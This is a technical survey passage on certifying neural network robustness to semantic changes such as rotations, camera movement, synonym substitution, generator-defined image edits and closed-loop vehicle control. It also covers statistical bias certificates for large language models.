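In 2019, DeepG certified rotations of up to 30° in either direction for 87.8% of the MNIST digits that the network labelled correctly, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77% and interval bounds certified none. The network's training mattered as much as the verifier. After standard training, DeepG certified only 12% of digits for these shifts, and reaching 77% required both shifted training images and adversarial training on pixel noise.

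Later work made the enclosure tighter and much faster to compute. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced each single line with several joined segments. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) kept the single line but proved that the best one always touches at least one sampled point. Its tool, Super-DeepG, can therefore try each point and compute the best slope from a formula, for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. For MNIST and rotations of up to 30°, it certified 98 of 100 images in 0.4 seconds each. With the same settings, DeepG also certified 98 but took 211 seconds per image on an ordinary processor.

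Faster verification allows the range of rotations to be split into more pieces, which makes the analysis more precise. When Cohen and colleagues split the 60° range into pieces of 6°, they certified 86% of the digits. With pieces of 1°, they certified 98%, which is every digit the network labels correctly. They certified a smaller share of harder images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, they certified rotations of up to 5° for 18% of images, using a network without special training for rotation.

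### How large a piece to try next

Splitting requires choosing how wide to make each piece. If a piece is too wide, the verifier fails and the time is lost, but very narrow pieces take too many runs. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, a tool that predicts a good width from earlier attempts.

VeeP starts at the unaltered image and works outwards. After each attempt it records how long the verifier took and by what margin the proof succeeded or failed. On large networks the running time grows roughly exponentially with the width δ of the piece, so the certified range gained per minute follows a curve of the form αδ·exp(−βδ), which peaks at δ = 1/β. VeeP estimates β from recent attempts and picks the width with the highest expected gain among those it predicts the verifier can prove. A poor prediction wastes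 time but cannot create a false certificate, since the verifier still checks every piece.

VeeP certified on average 96% of the range up to the nearest known failure in 29 minutes. Halving a piece of the range whenever its proof failed certified 74% in 54 minutes. Most runs had a 90-minute limit. The difference was greatest on large networks. For brightness changes on an ImageNet classifier, VeeP certified 92% of the range in 130 minutes on eight GPUs, while halving had certified 6% when it reached the three-hour limit.

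### Random angles instead of random pixels

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies randomized smoothing to the parameter of the change. For brightness, the noise is a random shift of the whole image. Two brightness shifts in a row make another brightness shift, so the smoothing radius measures brightness instead of pixel distance. If the noise has standard deviation 0.2 and the classifier picks the same class on 99% of the draws, the label holds for every shift up to about 0.47 (0.2 × 2.33).

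This argument fails when pixels saturate, because two pixels that have both reached white stay equal under any later shift. Li and colleagues define the change as (1 + c)x + b, with no limit at black or white. Their brightness certificates therefore apply to a slightly different change from the one in Semantify-NN, and one that is less realistic for cameras.

Two rotations in a row do not exactly equal one rotation by the combined angle, because each one blends pixels and blurs the image slightly. Li and colleagues therefore choose a finite set of angles and use ordinary smoothing to certify a small ball of pixel changes around each rotated image. They then compute a bound M on the distance from the image at any angle in between to the nearest of these rotated images. If M is smaller than the radius of every ball, the balls together contain all the rotated images. M serves the same purpose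 as the error allowance for generators in the previous section, but a formula gives a proven value for M.

Smoothing scales to ImageNet, unlike the earlier linear bounds. On 500 test images, the smoothed classifier was correct with a certificate for 30.4% under rotations of up to 30°, and for 70% under brightness shifts of up to 40%. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Smoothing improved robustness to brightness shifts, since attacks reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy to 18.4%. Its benefit for rotation is doubtful, because the smoothed classifier withstood attacks on 37.8% of images and the unprotected one on 37.0%. Under changes of scale, the unprotected classifier did better, with 49.8% against 36.4%. Attacks can miss failures, so these numbers may overstate robustness, but they suggest that smoothing made certification possible on ImageNet while losing some of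 the performance it was meant to protect.

### Turning the picture and turning the camera

Rotating a digital image models most camera movement poorly. When a camera swings to one side, nearer parts of a road sign grow and parallel edges converge, which no combination of rotation, scaling and shearing can reproduce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact formula for how the image of a flat object changes as the camera moves. A homography, the map between two views of the same plane, divides each pixel's coordinates by a term that depends on depth. The paper extends the piecewise bounds of Batten and colleagues to cover this division.

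The formula is exact if the object is flat, nothing blocks the view, and the engineers know the lens distortion. If the camera only turns about its own centre, the formula holds for scenes of any shape. The engineers must still fill the part of the new view that lay outside the old picture. For turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they repeated the edge or mirrored the content. A real camera would record what was actually there, which no rule can recover from a single photograph.

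Their case study is a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. The network was not trained for robustness, so better figures are probably possible. Even so, 10 centimetres is a meaningful distance, unlike the hundredth of a millimetre in the MetaRoom example, where the verifier used only a box of pixel ranges.

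The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificate covers the whole range. Networks and test samples differ between rows, so the table shows roughly what accuracies are possible but does not rank the methods. Li and colleagues reported the DeepG figure.

| Change | Images | Source | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
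| Rotation, ±30° | MNIST | Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | 98% | certain |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | Balunović and colleagues, 2019 | 62.5% | certain |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | 65% | certain |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues, 2020 | 70.6% | 99.9% confidence |
| Rotation, ±5° | TinyImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | 18% | certain |
| Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | Li and colleagues, 2020 | 30.4% | 99.9% confidence |
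| Camera turn to one side, 0–5° | CIFAR-10 | Durand and colleagues, 2026 | 7% | certain |
| Camera rotation, 1° | Runways | Durand and colleagues, 2026 | 1% | certain |

### Lists of synonyms

For text, the simplest rule is a list of permitted replacements for each word. The resulting set of sentences is finite but usually too large to check one by one. A 20-word sentence with four choices for each word has 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, versions, and classifying them at a million per second would take almost two weeks.

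*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) bounds the network's output for all versions of a text at once. The method finds the smallest box containing the vectors of the permitted words at each position, then propagates these boxes through the network as intervals. The bounds are loose for a network with ordinary training, so Jia and colleagues train the network to minimise the upper bound on its loss, which makes the bounds much tighter.

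Boxes also contain points unrelated to any word. Suppose two synonyms have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the margin is v1 + v2 − 0.5. Both words have a margin of 0.5, but the box around them includes (0, 0), where the margin is −0.5. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) instead uses a simplex, which contains only weighted averages of the permitted words' vectors. In this example, every such average has a margin of 0.5, so the proof succeeds. The simplex also requires little computation, because a linear layer reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners, which are the word vectors.

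Interval bounds loosen so quickly with network depth that *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for the language model BERT. The paper's own method, which adds random noise in a latent space, certified 76.5% of IMDB film reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews against word substitution. A competing method based on random synonyms gained some robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%.

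*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) uses a deterministic method. Its tool, DeepT, describes a set of vectors as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. Terms that share an unknown can later cancel, as the brightness shift b did in the two-pixel example. Transformers multiply such values together and pass them through the softmax function, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1, so DeepT needs special bounds for both operations. It certified perturbations 28 times larger on average than the best earlier method did, and it could certify long sentences in which any word might be replaced by a synonym.

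Modern language models read pieces of words, which complicates verification. A synonym may have more pieces than the original word, which moves every later piece to a new position, so the boxes no longer line up. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) states that interval methods cannot handle models that read characters or pieces of words. That claim is too strong for characters, since the simplex method verified single-character replacements, but the problem remains for pieces of words.

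A certificate based on a list of word substitutions covers only the sentences that the list generates. If the list allows replacing "right" with "correct", the certificate must also hold for "turn correct at the lights". Such nonsense sentences do not invalidate a successful proof, but they can make a true property harder to prove. Missing paraphrases are a bigger problem. "Take a right at the lights" means the same as "turn right at the lights", but the certificate does not cover it because no word-for-word replacement produces it.

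### What lies inside a region of embedding space

To include freer rewordings, a verifier can check a region of embedding space. The proof is then about vectors, so someone must still show which sentences have vectors in that region. Casadio and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between the region and the meaning it is supposed to represent.

A region may leave out sentences that mean the same as the original, and it may contain sentences that mean something else. Both problems matter for the safeNLP benchmark from the first section. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, one of its tasks is to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a human or a machine. The classifier may miss a rewording of this question that falls outside the verified box. If the box also contains unrelated sentences, the verifier may prove that the classifier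 gives them the wrong label.

A box is likely to omit some rewordings even when its range on each dimension seems wide. Suppose a new rewording has a 95% chance of falling within a safeNLP box's range on each of its 30 dimensions, independently of the others. Its chance of falling inside the box is then 0.95^30, or about 21%. Real dimensions are seldom independent, so the true share of rewordings inside the box may well be higher, but finding it requires measurement.

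Casadio and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report generalisability and embedding error as well as verifiability, which is the share of regions for which a proof succeeds. Generalisability measures how many unseen rewordings fall in the verified regions, and embedding error measures how often a region contains sentences that do not belong there. Verifiability and generalisability trade off, since a tiny region is easy to verify but contains almost no unseen rewordings. Casadio and colleagues eased this trade-off by shaping regions around real rewordings, training the classifier on those regions, choosing a better embedding model, and discarding generated rewordings whose vectors pointed too far away from the original's. The metrics make the gap measurable and these remedies narrow it, but the remedies are heuristics and do not close it.

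### Bounding the chance of a bad answer

None of these proofs extends to the large language models in general use. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al.) proposes a weaker guarantee that applies to them. It specifies a probability distribution over sets of prompts and bounds the probability that the model's answers to a randomly drawn set are biased. The prompts in a set differ only in the demographic group they mention, and all begin with the same random prefix, such as a string of random tokens or a variant of a known jailbreak (a text meant to disable a model's safeguards). A detector judges whether the answers treat the groups differently.

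The calculation is the same as in an opinion poll. If 10 of 100 independent draws produce biased answers, the lower limit is the bias rate at which 10 or more biased answers would occur 2.5% of the time, which is 4.9%. The upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, which is 17.6%. The certificate therefore gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.9% to 17.6% for the true rate. With 100 biased answers in 1,000 draws, the interval narrows to 8.2% to 12.0%. This method, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, assumes only that the draws are independent and come from the stated distribution. It needs no access to the model's weights and works equally well for models of any size.

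Unlike a worst-case proof, this certificate does not rule out every failure in its set. If 100 draws produce no biased answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 3.6%. With a 20-token prefix and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible prefixes, so a rate of 3.6% would leave some 10^98 that cause failures, and an attacker needs only one. A failure rate of 0.1% would go undetected in 1,000 draws 37% of the time, but a person who tried 5,000 random prompts would have a more than 99% chance of seeing a failure. The confidence level also applies to each certificate separately, so someone who issues 1,000 certificates at 95% confidence should expect up to 50 of them to be false.

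Chaudhary and colleagues used the same approach for knowledge comprehension, drawing questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts in which labelled links connect the entries. *Lumos* (2025) generalises the idea into a programming language for specifications, where a short program defines the distribution of prompts by generating them at random. One example uses PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph. The program picks a drug, a disease it treats and a disease for which it is contraindicated, then generates a question about which drug treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second. It adds three wrong drugs, after checking that none is also correct, and shuffles the four options.

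The result depends heavily on how the program picks the drug. Suppose the program picks every drug with equal probability, 2% of drugs account for half of all prescriptions, and the model fails on exactly those drugs. The model's true score under the specification is 98%, but it would get half the questions wrong if drugs appeared as often as they are actually prescribed. The certificate would therefore be misleading about medical use, even though it is valid for its stated distribution.

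Certificates of bias also depend on what the comparison means, because language models often change their answers when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that tests with pairs of prompts tacitly treat any difference in the answers as an effect of the demographic attribute, and uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. Suppose that replacing "he" with "she" changes the answer in 120 of 1,000 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 10% to 14%. If a paraphrase that keeps "he" changes the answer just as often, that interval is correct but provides no evidence of gender bias.

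## Changes of meaning produced by a generative model

A generator g can learn changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as turning a photographed face to the side or making it ten years older. The verifier then checks the classifier's outputs f(g(z)) over a set of latent codes z. In two examples from Mirman and colleagues, this set is a line segment in latent space. To turn a head, the segment runs from the code of a face to the code of its mirror image. To add a moustache, it starts at the code of one face and follows the direction that separates faces with moustaches from faces without.

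### Following a line through the network

A line segment is easy to propagate through a ReLU network. The linear part of each layer turns a segment into another segment. ReLU units are linear on either side of zero, so the segment bends only where the input to some unit changes sign. ExactLine, introduced by Sotoudeh and Thakur in 2019, finds these points, cuts the segment there and passes the pieces to the next layer. The result is a chain of segments containing exactly the outputs the network can produce from the original segment.

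Take a generator of two-pixel images, g(z) = (z, relu(2z − 1)), with z between 0 and 1. Its path leads from a black image, (0, 0), to a white one, (1, 1). The ReLU unit switches on at z = 1/2, so the path is a chain of two segments that meet at (1/2, 0). Let the classifier's margin be

|x1 − x2| + |x1 + x2 − 1| − 0.2,

where two ReLU units compute each absolute value. The expression x1 + x2 − 1 changes sign at z = 2/3, which adds one more cut. The margin is linear on each of the three pieces, so its smallest value must occur at an end or a cut. At z = 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 the margin is 0.8, 0.8, 0.13 and 0.8. The classifier is therefore right along the whole path.

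No method that encloses the path in a single convex set can prove this, because the set would also contain the average of the two ends. That average is the grey image (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.2. It corresponds to the double exposure of a head and its mirror image. Mirman and colleagues tried two precise convex methods on lines between 100 pairs of handwritten digits, and neither proved anything. A faster convex method also failed on every pair of celebrity faces.

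The exact method is instead limited by memory, because in the worst case the number of segments grows exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues observe that better generators tend to produce more segments, since a detailed and varied path needs more bends. Exact verification is therefore hardest for the generators whose images are most worth checking.

### Replacing short segments with boxes

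Mirman and colleagues' tool, ApproxLine, keeps the long segments exact and encloses groups of short neighbouring ones in boxes. It passes the segments through the next layer as ExactLine does and uses interval arithmetic for the boxes. It also gives each segment or box a weight, equal to the share of the original line it represents, so it can bound how much of the line has a property even if the property fails somewhere.

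The worked example starts with two-pixel images. The generator turns a line in latent space into a chain through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The chain's four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

1. A ReLU layer sets negative values to zero. The first and third segments cross from positive to negative or back at their midpoints, so the tool cuts each in half. There are now six segments, with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.
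2. The first five segments are short and close together. The tool encloses them in one box, in which the first coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 4.5. The box gets their total weight of 0.6. Four points now describe the whole set, where the exact chain needs seven.
3. The last layer computes a score for each of two classes. Class 1 has the higher score everywhere in the box, so all of its 0.6 counts.
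4. The remaining segment contains a point where class 1 scores 2.75 and class 2 scores 3. The segment as a whole fails the test, and its 0.4 does not count.

The proved lower bound is therefore 0.6, meaning that at least 60% of the line receives class 1. The tool can improve this bound because the weight is spread evenly along the segment. It can cut the segment where the two scores are equal and count the part where class 1 scores higher. A box cannot be refined this way, since its weight might lie anywhere inside it. If class 1 had scored higher in only part of the box, the box would have added nothing to the lower bound and all of its 0.6 to the upper bound.

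On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the generator had 74,128 neurons, and the classifier, which detected 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young", had 24,676. For 100 pairs of celebrities with matching attributes, ApproxLine bounded the share of the line between them on which the detector's answers stay the same. The upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and computing them took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory on the same pairs. Random sampling often hit the one-minute limit, because an interval that narrow at 99.99% confidence takes about 1.4 million images if the true share is 90%.

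Narrow bounds mean that the share is known precisely, but it may still be low. The bounds also describe a share of the latent line, not of real views. If the generator produces most of the rotation in the middle tenth of the line, a detector could fail at most angles and still be consistent on 90% of the line.

### When a moustache brings a beard

For one face, Mirman and colleagues proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stay the same along the whole line that adds a moustache. The detector's output for "no beard" was stable on only part of the line, between 83.522% and 83.528% of it. Sampling would need over two billion images to match that precision. In another test, at least 32 of the 40 attributes were stable as one head turned.

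The generator may have added a beard along with the moustache, so the beard result doesn't necessarily mean that the detector confuses the two. The moustache direction comes from comparing the codes of training photographs with and without moustaches, and men with moustaches often have beards too. Suppose 80% of the people with moustaches in the collection have beards, compared with 10% of the others, and each attribute adds a fixed vector to the code. The difference between the two group averages is then the moustache vector plus 0.7 times the beard vector. Mirman and colleagues move the face by twice this difference, which in this example would add 1.4 times the beard vector, so even a perfect detector should change its answer somewhere along that line.

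A latent direction is called entangled if it changes more than the attribute it is named after. Entanglement undermines the premise that latent variables have the meanings given in the specification. It can make a good classifier fail verification, as in the beard example, or let a bad one pass if a second change makes images with the first change easier to classify correctly. A generator that hardly changes the image is even worse, because any classifier would get a perfect certificate with a decoder that draws the same frontal face for every code.

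Mirman and colleagues recognise that the interpretation of the result depends on which network one trusts. If one trusts the detector, the calculation tests the generator, and vice versa. If one trusts neither, it shows only whether the two agree. The number is the same in all three cases, so one has to look at the images to find the cause of a failure.

The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renamed the tool GenProve and kept both kinds of guarantee, the full proof and the bounded share. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) reports that GenProve fully proved 23.8% of queries on a model with 64,000 activations. This rate is a better guide to what the method can do than the earlier counts of 30 and 32 attributes, each of which came from a single face.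 The bounded share remains useful for queries without a full proof.

### Training directions to change one thing

One remedy is to build a generator with cleaner latent directions. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan et al., 2023) presents GCERT, a framework that expresses many kinds of change as directions in latent space, including weather effects, artistic styles and the opening and closing of eyes. GCERT aims to make these directions independent and continuous. Independence means that moving along one direction leaves the rest of the content unchanged. Continuity means that the change builds up gradually, so that codes between open and closed eyes give half-closed ones. A ReLU generator is always continuous in the mathematical sense, but nearly all of the change may still occur within a hundredth of the line between two codes.

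A straight line between the codes of two arbitrary photographs is not guaranteed to have either property, and nor are the directions of an ordinary generator, so GCERT retrains the generator to provide both. It also gives the generator a piecewise-linear output layer. Many image generators end in a smooth function such as tanh, which keeps pixel values within range but bends every segment into a curve, and ExactLine's method of cutting segments and mapping their endpoints is not exact for curves.

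With these modifications, Yuan and colleagues completely verified networks against such semantic changes for the first time with moderate computation, in experiments on digits, faces and driving scenes. GCERT also works with incomplete verifiers and with verifiers that bound a share of the line.

A complete verifier gives a definite answer about the path that the retrained generator produces. If the moustache direction still adds some beard after training, that answer covers both changes together. Making the directions independent also has a drawback, because moustaches and beards tend to occur together. A direction that adds only a moustache therefore leads to a less common kind of face, with fewer examples in the generator's training data.

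Hanspal and Lomuscio instead use labels to train particular latent coordinates to represent named changes, so that moving one coordinate from 0 to 1 might change an image from no glasses to glasses. To measure entanglement, they encode images with a known attribute and divide the highest value among the other coordinates by the value of the coordinate for that attribute. The ratio was low with labelled training and close to 1 without it, which means that without labels the attribute was spread over several coordinates.

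For many images, a classifier could be verified over nearly the full range of a labelled coordinate, but only over much smaller ranges of an unlabelled one. Decoded images showed that changing some of the unlabelled coordinates turned the object into one of a different class, so the classifier was right to change its answer. This may explain the smaller ranges. But the approach needs a label for every named change, and combining good images with clean coordinates became harder as the number of latent dimensions grew.

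### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

Better images and easier proofs pull against each other as long as the verifier has to go through a decoder. Hanspal and Lomuscio's main contribution is a way to take the decoder out. They split the classifier into its early layers φ, which extract features, and its remaining layers h, which make the decision. After φ they attach an encoding head e, a small network that turns the features into a latent code without losing information, so that its inverse e⁻¹ recovers the features exactly. For an image x with code z = e(φ(x)), the classifier's answer is

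h(φ(x)) = h(e⁻¹(z)).

The verifier then only has to check h(e⁻¹(z)) for every z in the chosen set. A decoder still helps to train the latent space and converts any counterexample into an image, but the proof does not use it.

They compared the two designs on a small classifier that labels celebrity photographs as male or female. In each of 100 queries, they checked whether the label stays the same along the line between the codes of a face and its mirror image. FID is a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better.

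| What the verifier goes through | FID of the decoder | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small decoder, then whole classifier | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder, then whole classifier | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder, then whole classifier | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| Inverse head with 32 dimensions, then last layers | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
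| Inverse head with 392 dimensions, then last layers | 102 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The decoder that produced the best images allowed no proofs, while the encoding head allowed at least 88 in every version tested. The encoding head did about as well on larger classifiers, allowing proofs for 95 or 96 of 100 queries on a face classifier with 72,000 ReLU units, and for 92 to 96 on ResNet-18 networks that classify faces, traffic signs and three-dimensional objects.

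Speed explains only part of this difference, because the two designs check different statements. The first checks the classifier's answers to decoded images, many of which are blurred, so the decoder may have caused some of the 39 failures in the top row. The second checks only the last layers, and in the version with 32 dimensions this part has a single layer of 64 activations. If that part were entirely linear, every line with correctly labelled ends would pass, because the margin along the line would stay between its values at the two ends, for example 0.3 and 0.1. A high success rate is therefore unsurprising when so little of the network is left to verify.

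Moving the work into the early layers is legitimate because the certificate holds for the whole classifier on every real image whose code lies in the set. To check whether it applies to a given image, one only has to run the encoder, whereas a design with a decoder has to search for a code that reproduces the image. The proof cannot show that photographs of the turning head have codes on the line. Hanspal and Lomuscio say that their method does not solve this problem, which is another form of the coverage premise.

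For objects and signs that they could turn by known amounts, they measured how far the codes of the intermediate views lay from the line between the codes of the two extreme views. The distances were mostly small compared with those in an untrained latent space, but they were not zero, and the certificate covers only codes exactly on the line.

The natural repair is to thicken the line, but the methods struggle to verify the resulting region. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all 32 latent coordinates vary at once around the code of an image, the largest change they could verify was 0.01 per coordinate, and they could verify it for fewer than 10% of queries. This region is tiny, since the latent coordinates have a standard deviation of roughly 1. The smallest distance marked on the scale of their measurements, 0.3 per dimension, is 30 times as large. The high success rates in the table thus depend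 on checking a set that almost no real images fall exactly within.

A counterexample may also be spurious, because a code on which the last layers fail may correspond to no actual image. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore decode each code and run the whole classifier on the resulting image. The classifier also failed on the image for only 34% of the face counterexamples, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short search around each spurious one then found a genuine counterexample for every face query and for 92% of the sign queries. For faces, this search typically took about three steps, while a search from scratch took 174. Even a spurious counterexample therefore helps show where a classifier is weak.

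### Unit tests for a trained model

*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces AuditAI, a framework in which the classifier and the generator share one encoder and one latent space. The classifier makes its decision from the latent code, so a verifier can bound its output over a range of codes with simple intervals. The generator shows what a change in the code looks like.

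The purpose is to let an auditor check a model that someone else trained. The auditor writes the requirements as unit tests, a software engineering term for small checks that each cover one behaviour. As Bharadhwaj and colleagues define them, a test might require accuracy above 95% under a controlled variation with a clear meaning. The developer can also train the model against the same interval bounds, which makes it more likely to pass.

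On ImageNet photographs, models trained this way had a verified accuracy of 88% for latent changes 20% larger than those tolerated by models trained on pixel bounds, according to the *audit ai* project page. The changes were 25% larger on average when measured in pixels. The corresponding increases were 22% for chest X-rays, 19% for scenes and 24% for faces.

These gains are smaller than they may appear. According to NVIDIA, the evaluation projects the pixel bound into latent space and compares it with AuditAI's bound. It therefore measures only how far each guarantee extends along changes that the generator can make. A pixel ball also covers changes that the generator cannot make, such as faint noise, so neither guarantee includes the other.

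Bharadhwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge the generated images, and people could not tell them from real photographs for variations of up to 62% of the nominal values in pixel space. This is good evidence that the images are realistic, but it does not show whether a latent direction changes only the attribute it is named after, or whether the generator can produce all the variation found in, for example, X-rays from another hospital.

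### Diffusion models

All the generators above are autoencoders or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a code into an image in one pass. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, running a large network at each one. Nobody appears to have verified a classifier through a modern image diffusion model.

The closest result is in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, where Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained small GANs and diffusion models to generate paths, for instance through a maze. They looked for boxes in latent space from which every generated path satisfies a rule, such as keeping away from the walls. Their algorithm searches for a promising code, draws a small box around it, and enlarges the box for as long as the verifier can prove that every path generated from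 it satisfies the rule. The planner then draws its codes only from the proved boxes. In the maze, this restriction raised the share of the diffusion model's paths that satisfied the rule from 26% to 100%, by construction.

To make this feasible, Giacomarra and colleagues cut the diffusion process to six steps and removed the random noise normally added at each step, so that the path depends only on the starting code. One verifier run still took about 120 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for a GAN. The boxes start at 0.01 in each direction and grow by 0.005 at a time, so reaching 0.05 takes nine runs, or about 18 hours. A three-dimensional task, flying a drone between buildings, was infeasible with the diffusion model but worked with the GAN.

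The size of the latent space is one obstacle. In a standard diffusion model, the starting noise has as many dimensions as the output. Each maze path had 17 points in the plane, or 34 numbers, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. Some image generators run diffusion in a compressed space, but in the first versions of Stable Diffusion that space still had 16,384 dimensions.

High dimension matters less for planning than for robustness, because a planner needs only some safe paths, so a small box is enough. A robustness proof has to cover the variation that occurs, and small boxes cover almost none of it. Even around the most likely code, a box that extends 0.05 either way in each of 34 dimensions contains less than 10^-47 of the probability.

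Checking a line instead of a box would avoid the problem of dimension but not of depth. Each denoising step sends the chain of segments through the network again, which can multiply the segments, and loose bounds at one step loosen the bounds at the next. Giacomarra and colleagues found plain interval bounds useless even for their small models and had to use linear ones. Image diffusion networks also contain attention layers and smooth activation functions, which bend line segments into curves, so ExactLine's cuts would no longer give an exact result.

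Engineers could train a small one-step generator to imitate a diffusion model, then use it in the verification instead. The proof would cover the small generator's images, so the allowance for coverage would have to include its imitation errors. Text prompts are also hard to verify over, because "the same street in heavy rain" doesn't specify a numerical interval for a verifier to check.

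## Replacing a camera with a generative model to verify a controller

Most of the checks so far concern a network's answer to a single image. A network that steers or brakes a vehicle also affects which images it receives next, so its errors can build up or cancel out over time. Engineers call this a closed loop. Each pass through it has four steps:

1. The vehicle is in some state s, for example 40 metres from an obstacle and moving at 15 metres per second.
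2. The camera records an image P(s, e), which depends on the state and on surroundings e such as light and weather.
3. The controller, a neural network C, turns the image into an action u, such as how hard to brake.
4. The vehicle moves to a new state f(s, u), which follows from the laws of motion.

Safety is easy to express in terms of the state, but a verifier cannot analyze the loop because nobody has a formula for P. Researchers therefore train a generator g to render an image from the state s and a few latent variables z. Replacing the camera's P(s, e) with g(s, z) gives a surrogate system. As before, the verifier can treat g and C as one network with few inputs.

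The usual specification is a reach-avoid property. From every starting state in a given set, and whatever values in Z the latents take along the way, the vehicle must enter a goal set within a fixed number of steps and never enter an unsafe set. For emergency braking, the goal set is a speed of zero and the unsafe set is a distance of zero.

As the earlier example of mislabelled distances showed, the generator must produce every real image from the state in which the camera would record it, not just from some state.

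### An aircraft on a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The state has two variables, the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A network estimates both from a wing camera's image, and a controller uses these estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The generator produces an image from p, θ and two noise latents, which represent variation along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. It was trained on 10,000 images from the X-Plane flight simulator, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

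Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all the states in the cell and all the latent values. They used these bounds to find the cells the aircraft could occupy next. Working back from the cells beyond the runway's edge, they marked every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. The unmarked cells are proved safe, and they include every position on the runway as long as the heading error is fairly small. In the cells without a proof, the aircraft is near the edge and heading outwards, and probably has no time to turn. The researchers also calculated forwards and proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10° comes close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

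These proofs required changes to the generator. A convolutional generator was too complex for the verifier, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain network with four layers of 256 units to imitate it. An alternative training method gave a generator that drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered images that contain a dash. Latent values near the limits of −1 and 1 often produced images with artefacts, so they also cut the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent square.

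To measure coverage, they used the verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce. For the generator they chose, the worst match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The cut to ±0.8 did not noticeably worsen the matches, which suggests that it removed few realistic images. However, the measure uses only training images, so it probably overstates how well the generator covers new ones.

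### How bounds grow over many steps

Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the controller outputs −x/2. The next state is x − x/2 = x/2, so the vehicle moves halfway to the centre at every step. A verifier that bounds the action separately from the state gets a range of −1/2 to 1/2. Adding this to the range of x gives a next state between −3/2 and 3/2, so the computed bounds grow even though the true set of states shrinks.

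*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) calls this one-step error and reduces it by composition, in which the verifier analyses the generator, the controller and the motion as one function. In the example, that function is x/2, and its range is exactly −1/2 to 1/2.

A further error arises when the verifier rounds the reachable states outwards to whole cells after each step. Cai and colleagues studied this error in an emergency braking system, where a car approaches a stopped vehicle and the controller issues 20 commands a second based on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but if it starts at the edge of its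 cell nearest the obstacle, it can cross into the next one. The verifier then counts that whole cell as reachable, including its nearest edge, so the same thing happens at the next step. In the verifier's analysis, the car eventually hits the obstacle. With single steps, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even for cars that were almost stationary and nearly 60 metres away.

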